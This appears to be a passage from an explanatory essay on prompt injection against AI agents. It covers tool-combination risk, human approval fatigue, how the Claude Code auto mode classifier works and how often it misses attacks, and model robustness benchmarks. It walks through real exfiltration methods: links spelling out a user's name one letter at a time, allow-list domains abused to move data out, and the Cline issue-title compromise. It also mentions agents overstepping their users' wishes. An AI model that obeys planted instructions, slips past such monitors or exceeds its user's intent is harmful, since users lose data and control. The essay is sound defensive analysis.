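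Only two of the 1,360 servers could do all three, so a user who picked one at random would almost never get the lethal trifecta. But Willison's concern is with combinations of servers, and the study's counts allow a rough estimate of how fast the risk grows as a user adds more. Of the 1,360 servers, 128 take in outside content, 155 read private data and 96 send data out. Few do more than one of these: two take in content and read private data, three read private data and send data out, and two take in content and send data out.

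Suppose a user installs ten servers at random. The chance that none of them takes in outside content is (1 − 128/1360)¹⁰, or about 37%. The chance that none reads private data is about 30%, and the chance that none sends data out is about 48%. These add up to 115% because the sum counts some sets of servers more than once. Subtracting the chances that both capabilities in each pair are missing (41% in total) and adding back the chance that all three are missing (4%) gives about 79%, the chance that at least one capability is missing. The other 21% of the time, the user has all three capabilities, the lethal trifecta. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

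| Servers installed | None takes in outside content | None reads private data | None sends data out | All three capabilities present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 89% | 93% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 61% | 55% | 69% | 4% |
| 10 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 21% |
| 20 | 14% | 9% | 23% | 60% |

(The published counts disagree with each other by a server or two, which is too little to affect these results.)

Real users probably reach the lethal trifecta sooner, because they choose servers that are useful together, such as one for email, one for files and one for the web. The study's counts are also likely to be low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or credentials that were hard for the researchers to get, and others needed complex environments that were hard to set up. The study's categories are narrower than Willison's. In one test Zhao and colleagues used a Gmail server's reading tool to take in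 outside content, and in another they used its sending tool to get data out. Willison counts an inbox as both private data and untrusted content, so by his definition that server alone would meet all three conditions.

The researchers then assembled ten toolchains, each with one tool for each capability, drawn mostly from popular servers. Nine combined tools from different servers, and one used only a Microsoft 365 server. The user made an ordinary request, such as fetching a web page, and the returned content contained the attacker's instructions. Nine of the ten toolchains leaked private data at least once in ten trials. A chain that fetched a page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail leaked in eight trials. The only chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model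 to connect.

Data leaked in only 36 of the 100 trials, so "nine out of ten" makes the attack sound more reliable than it was. The researchers used Cursor's default Auto setting, in which Cursor chooses the model, and had Cursor run every tool call without asking for approval. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nobody checks the tool calls. People often leave them unchecked; the researchers cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users, and over 40% of experienced ones, approve everything automatically.

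The attack's success depended heavily on the model. In a further experiment, the team tried the Gmail chain in five clients with three wordings of the attack. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. Users of either of the first two models were therefore safe from these particular attacks, even with all three conditions present. However, the researchers did not adapt the wordings to each model, so a persistent attacker might do better.

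There seems to be no replication with models from 2026. The closest study is *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), which also found that risk grows with the number of servers, but in a different situation, where the attacker controls one of them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the malicious server was the only one and 78.3% when the user had five servers in total. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

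### How often people refuse a dangerous call

If combinations of tools are hard to avoid, safety depends largely on whether people notice a bad tool call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports the largest test of whether they do. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier reviews its actions in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier would have blocked the command in 937 cases (89%). These included 800 cases in which the tester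 approved the command. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

People also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

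Anthropic designed and published this study to justify replacing human approval with its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. The calls in the WhatsApp attack looked harmless on screen, so users would probably catch fewer of those. Even if the true refusal rate were several times higher, most such commands would get through.

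An attack like the one on Supabase gives the user at least two chances to refuse a tool call, once when the agent reads the tokens and again when it writes them to the ticket. If users independently refused each of these calls 13.6% of the time, they would stop only about a quarter of attacks.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the comparison. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely. He pointed out that the classifier would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

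The study tests only part of his claim about users, because the testers approved commands but did not choose which servers to combine. People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security. A user has to be careful only once if they decide in advance that an agent with access to the company's database will have no other tools, provided that the database server is read-only.

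An administrator can also make that decision for users. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, Claude's directory now lists over 950 MCP servers, and an administrator can authorize a server once for a whole organization. The administrator may have security training, but that helps only if they consider the servers together, because employees receive all the approved servers.

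## 2026: models that resist injection and limits on what agents can send

Choosing safe combinations of tools would matter much less if models stopped following planted instructions. In some 2026 tests they had almost stopped, and some Anthropic employees began to describe the problem as nearly solved for users of the company's products.

### An email assistant that kept its secret

Some of the evidence comes from a public challenge to attack an AI assistant by email. Fernando Irarrázaval set up the assistant, Fiu, on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that connects to its owner's messaging services. The prize for the first person to get Fiu to reveal a file of credentials was $1,000 (hackmyclaw, 2026).

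Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and met all three of Willison's conditions. It could read the secret file, anyone could email it, and it could send email. Its only protection was a short prompt telling it not to reveal the file or reply without its owner's approval.

Nobody had obtained the secret after about 6,000 attempts. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) called this surprising and conceded that the labs' training appears to make such attacks "much harder to pull off". He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

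The setup favoured Fiu in two ways. It was supposed to reply only if an attack worked, so attackers learned almost nothing from their failures. Irarrázaval reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that most of the first 4,000 emails were one-shot attempts, and he thought a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous. The volume of attacks also alerted Fiu. After a few hundred, it began skipping emails as probable injections, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. An ordinary assistant would receive one malicious email among hundreds of harmless ones.

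### Opus 5 and auto mode

The case became stronger in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* has a longer version of his statement, which adds that with layered defences the attack success rate "drops to ~0".

Anthropic gives the figures in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. One benchmark, built with the security firm Gray Swan and others, uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier concluded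 that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

Claude Code's auto mode adds two checks around the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how they work:

1. When the agent reads a file, web page or tool result, a probe scans the text. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for the agent.
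2. When the agent wants to act, some low-risk actions go ahead without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools usually go to a classifier, which is itself an LLM.
3. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case more carefully and may clear it.
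4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the tool results because an attacker's text would be there. This resembles the separation in CaMeL, but an LLM still makes the final judgment, so auto mode is a guardrail. In early tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes with no attacker involved. In later tests with Apollo Research, a safety company, Anthropic cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to expose the classifier's weaknesses.

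### What zero in 720 supports

In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users, it published an evaluation it had commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs kept the 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a comparable review mode on. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

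The attacks were a fixed set, so the attackers could not adapt them to the models under test. Trajectory Labs had optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic states that they were new to every model in the evaluation. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 system card, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

Zero successes in 720 attempts don't rule out a small success rate for attacks like those in the test, and they set no limit on the success rate of new kinds of attack. If the attempts were independent, the highest success rate *p* compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 170 attempts. But the 720 attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If all ten repetitions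 of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%.

The evaluation also shows little about auto mode. With all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The zero is mainly evidence that the models resisted attacks tuned to an older model.

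The tests in the system card allow for more persistent attackers. The table shows how many scenarios an attacker broke at least once with the models' extended thinking on. The added safeguard is the probe in the coding and computer use tests and full auto mode in the browsing tests.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
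| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder reported the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, although the article notes that the zero depends on auto mode. The coding result is less comforting. With the probe on, only 0.18% of attempts succeeded, or about 14 out of 8,000, but the successes were concentrated in four scenarios, so the low average can hide a few situations in which persistence works.

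Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so many attempts and don't know the details of their target. The coding attacks also had to beat only the probe, not auto mode's classifier as well. On the other hand, the attack program had been optimized on earlier models. For previous models, Anthropic also reported a live contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

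### Willison's reply and the underlying cause

Willison responded on 8 August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals whatever data it can reach. Running a helper is a normal part of setting up software, so the command alone gives little sign of the theft.

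Willison still preferred deterministic limits after the reply. In March he had written that he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". But a deterministic classifier could also be wrong about some texts, and an attacker could look for those, so randomness isn't quite the problem. In August Willison said he was inspired to "double down" on finding productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

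Later that month Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison added a correction that it was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. The attack therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, but it shows that a model could resist every planted instruction and still run hostile code. Willison agreed with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep credentials away from them.

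A low attack success rate on a benchmark does not show whether a better model has removed the cause of prompt injection. The model may have resisted the attacks because it recognized familiar tricks, or because it correctly identified the text as coming from someone other than the user. Only the second ability would protect it against tricks it has never seen.

The role-confusion research suggests that, at least in early 2026, models were poor at recognizing where text came from. Ye and colleagues planted fabricated reasoning, written in the style of a model's own thoughts, in user prompts and tool results. Models mistook it for their own thinking, and attacks that otherwise almost never worked succeeded 60% of the time against leading models. The researchers measured the degree of confusion inside the model before it produced any text, and this measurement predicted whether an attack would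 succeed. In their dataset, rewriting the planted text in a different style while keeping its meaning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

These experiments predate Opus 5, so they can't show that it has the same weakness, but they explain why a model might do well on known attacks and fail on new ones. Ye and colleagues expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. Schneier's claim of impossibility is stronger than this evidence supports. One of his readers objected that an architecture that didn't process all text as a single undifferentiated stream might avoid the problem.

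### Limiting what an agent can send

Many researchers no longer rely on the model to refuse injected instructions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe recent work as converging on enforcing security outside the model. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, is a commercial example. It removes much of the agent's ability to communicate externally, which is one of the trifecta's three conditions.

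Lockdown Mode limits the outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading malicious instructions. According to the OpenAI help page that Willison quotes, instructions in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of an answer. An attacker might therefore distort a summary without being able to steal the documents being summarised.

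Planted text can also spread without any request to an attacker's server. In July Håkon Måløy described how Microsoft's Copilot for Word may copy hidden instructions from a source document into the one it is helping to write. If a colleague later uses the new document as a source, the instructions can spread again. After 144 days' notice, Microsoft had no fix for the whole class of attack.

Willison thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good" because its limits appeared to be deterministic and didn't depend on an AI system's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT without it does not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is "not meant for everyone". He recommended it to people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk, and for whom the loss of some functions is worthwhile.

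Anthropic built a narrower limit into the ordinary Claude chat application. Claude can draw on private memories of earlier conversations and has a tool for fetching web pages. An attacker could use a web page to try to make Claude fetch a web address containing those memories. To prevent this, Anthropic allowed the tool to fetch only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced the rule, so Claude could not fetch an address it had made up.

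The rule had a gap, which Ayush Paul found and Willison described in July 2026. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, with further letters behind each one, and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling the name. Claude never composed an address, but each link it chose revealed one letter to the site's owner. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the gap itself, and closed it by barring the tool from following links in fetched pages.

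Other allow-lists failed that year in the same way as the one in EchoLeak, by including a domain that could pass data to an attacker. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could contact only a short list of domains, but one of them was Anthropic's service for developers. The security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. The email application Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could collect private emails as form responses.

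### Whether useful agents need all three conditions

Critics of Willison's advice can argue that an agent needs all three conditions to be useful. An assistant that replies to email has to read messages from strangers, consult private information and write back. Restricting it to known recipients doesn't help if the attacker is the person it is answering. Coding agents need to read documentation and download packages, often on a machine that holds private code.

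Anthropic makes a version of this objection in its account of auto mode. It accepts that a sandbox is safe but calls it "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Auto mode is for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and for them it is a clear improvement even if Willison is right that only a sandbox is reliable.

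In an October 2025 talk, *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison said he got "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible but worried deeply about the risks. In December he let the Claude in Chrome extension, a browser agent, look through his account with the web-services company Cloudflare for a setting he had forgotten. It found the setting in under two minutes. Willison remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents and wrote that he had watched this one "like a hawk", but he called the experience very positive.

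This is consistent with his doubts about human review, because watching one short task is easier than approving commands all day. It also shows that he sometimes accepts a risk he would not want imposed on a product's users.

He answers the objection by suggesting limits on external communication, which usually reduce an agent's usefulness less than removing either of the other two conditions. This works well for a coding agent that needs only a few known sites, since its user can block everything else. The objection is stronger for an assistant whose job is to answer strangers. Its owner has to use measures like those Meta suggests for email assistants, or accept some risk of data theft.

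### The prediction of a disaster in 2026

Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in 1986, killing its seven crew members. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the accident partly to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organization breaks its own safety rules without consequences until the breach seems normal. Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, arguing that companies let agents act on untrusted output, see nothing go wrong, and relax supervision because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security.

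The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, showed how such an accident could start. Cline's developers had an AI agent sort new issues on their GitHub repository. Anyone could file an issue, and its title went into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan found that a malicious title could get the agent to install an attacker's software.

The developers had kept the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline away from the sorting agent, which read untrusted text, but the agent shared a file cache with the process that built nightly releases. The attacker's software could plant files in the cache, and the release process would load them and expose its publishing credentials.

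Cline did not deal promptly with Khan's private report, and an anonymous attacker published a compromised release. The release only installed OpenClaw on users' computers, but someone with the same credentials could have sent far more harmful code to every user who updated.

Willison did not count this as the disaster he had predicted. In May, two months after writing about Cline, he referred to a disaster "that we still haven't seen" and named Gemini Spark, Google's agent for email, files and calendars, as a possible candidate. In his archived security posts through the end of October, he neither reports such a disaster nor withdraws his preference for sandboxes. He does cover several serious incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. These don't fulfil his prediction, which was based on prompt injection, because the models weren't following instructions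 planted by an outsider.

A year without an accident would not settle the argument about normalized risk, because long accident-free periods are consistent with it. Willison's prediction has a deadline, so it is easier to test. In August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year".
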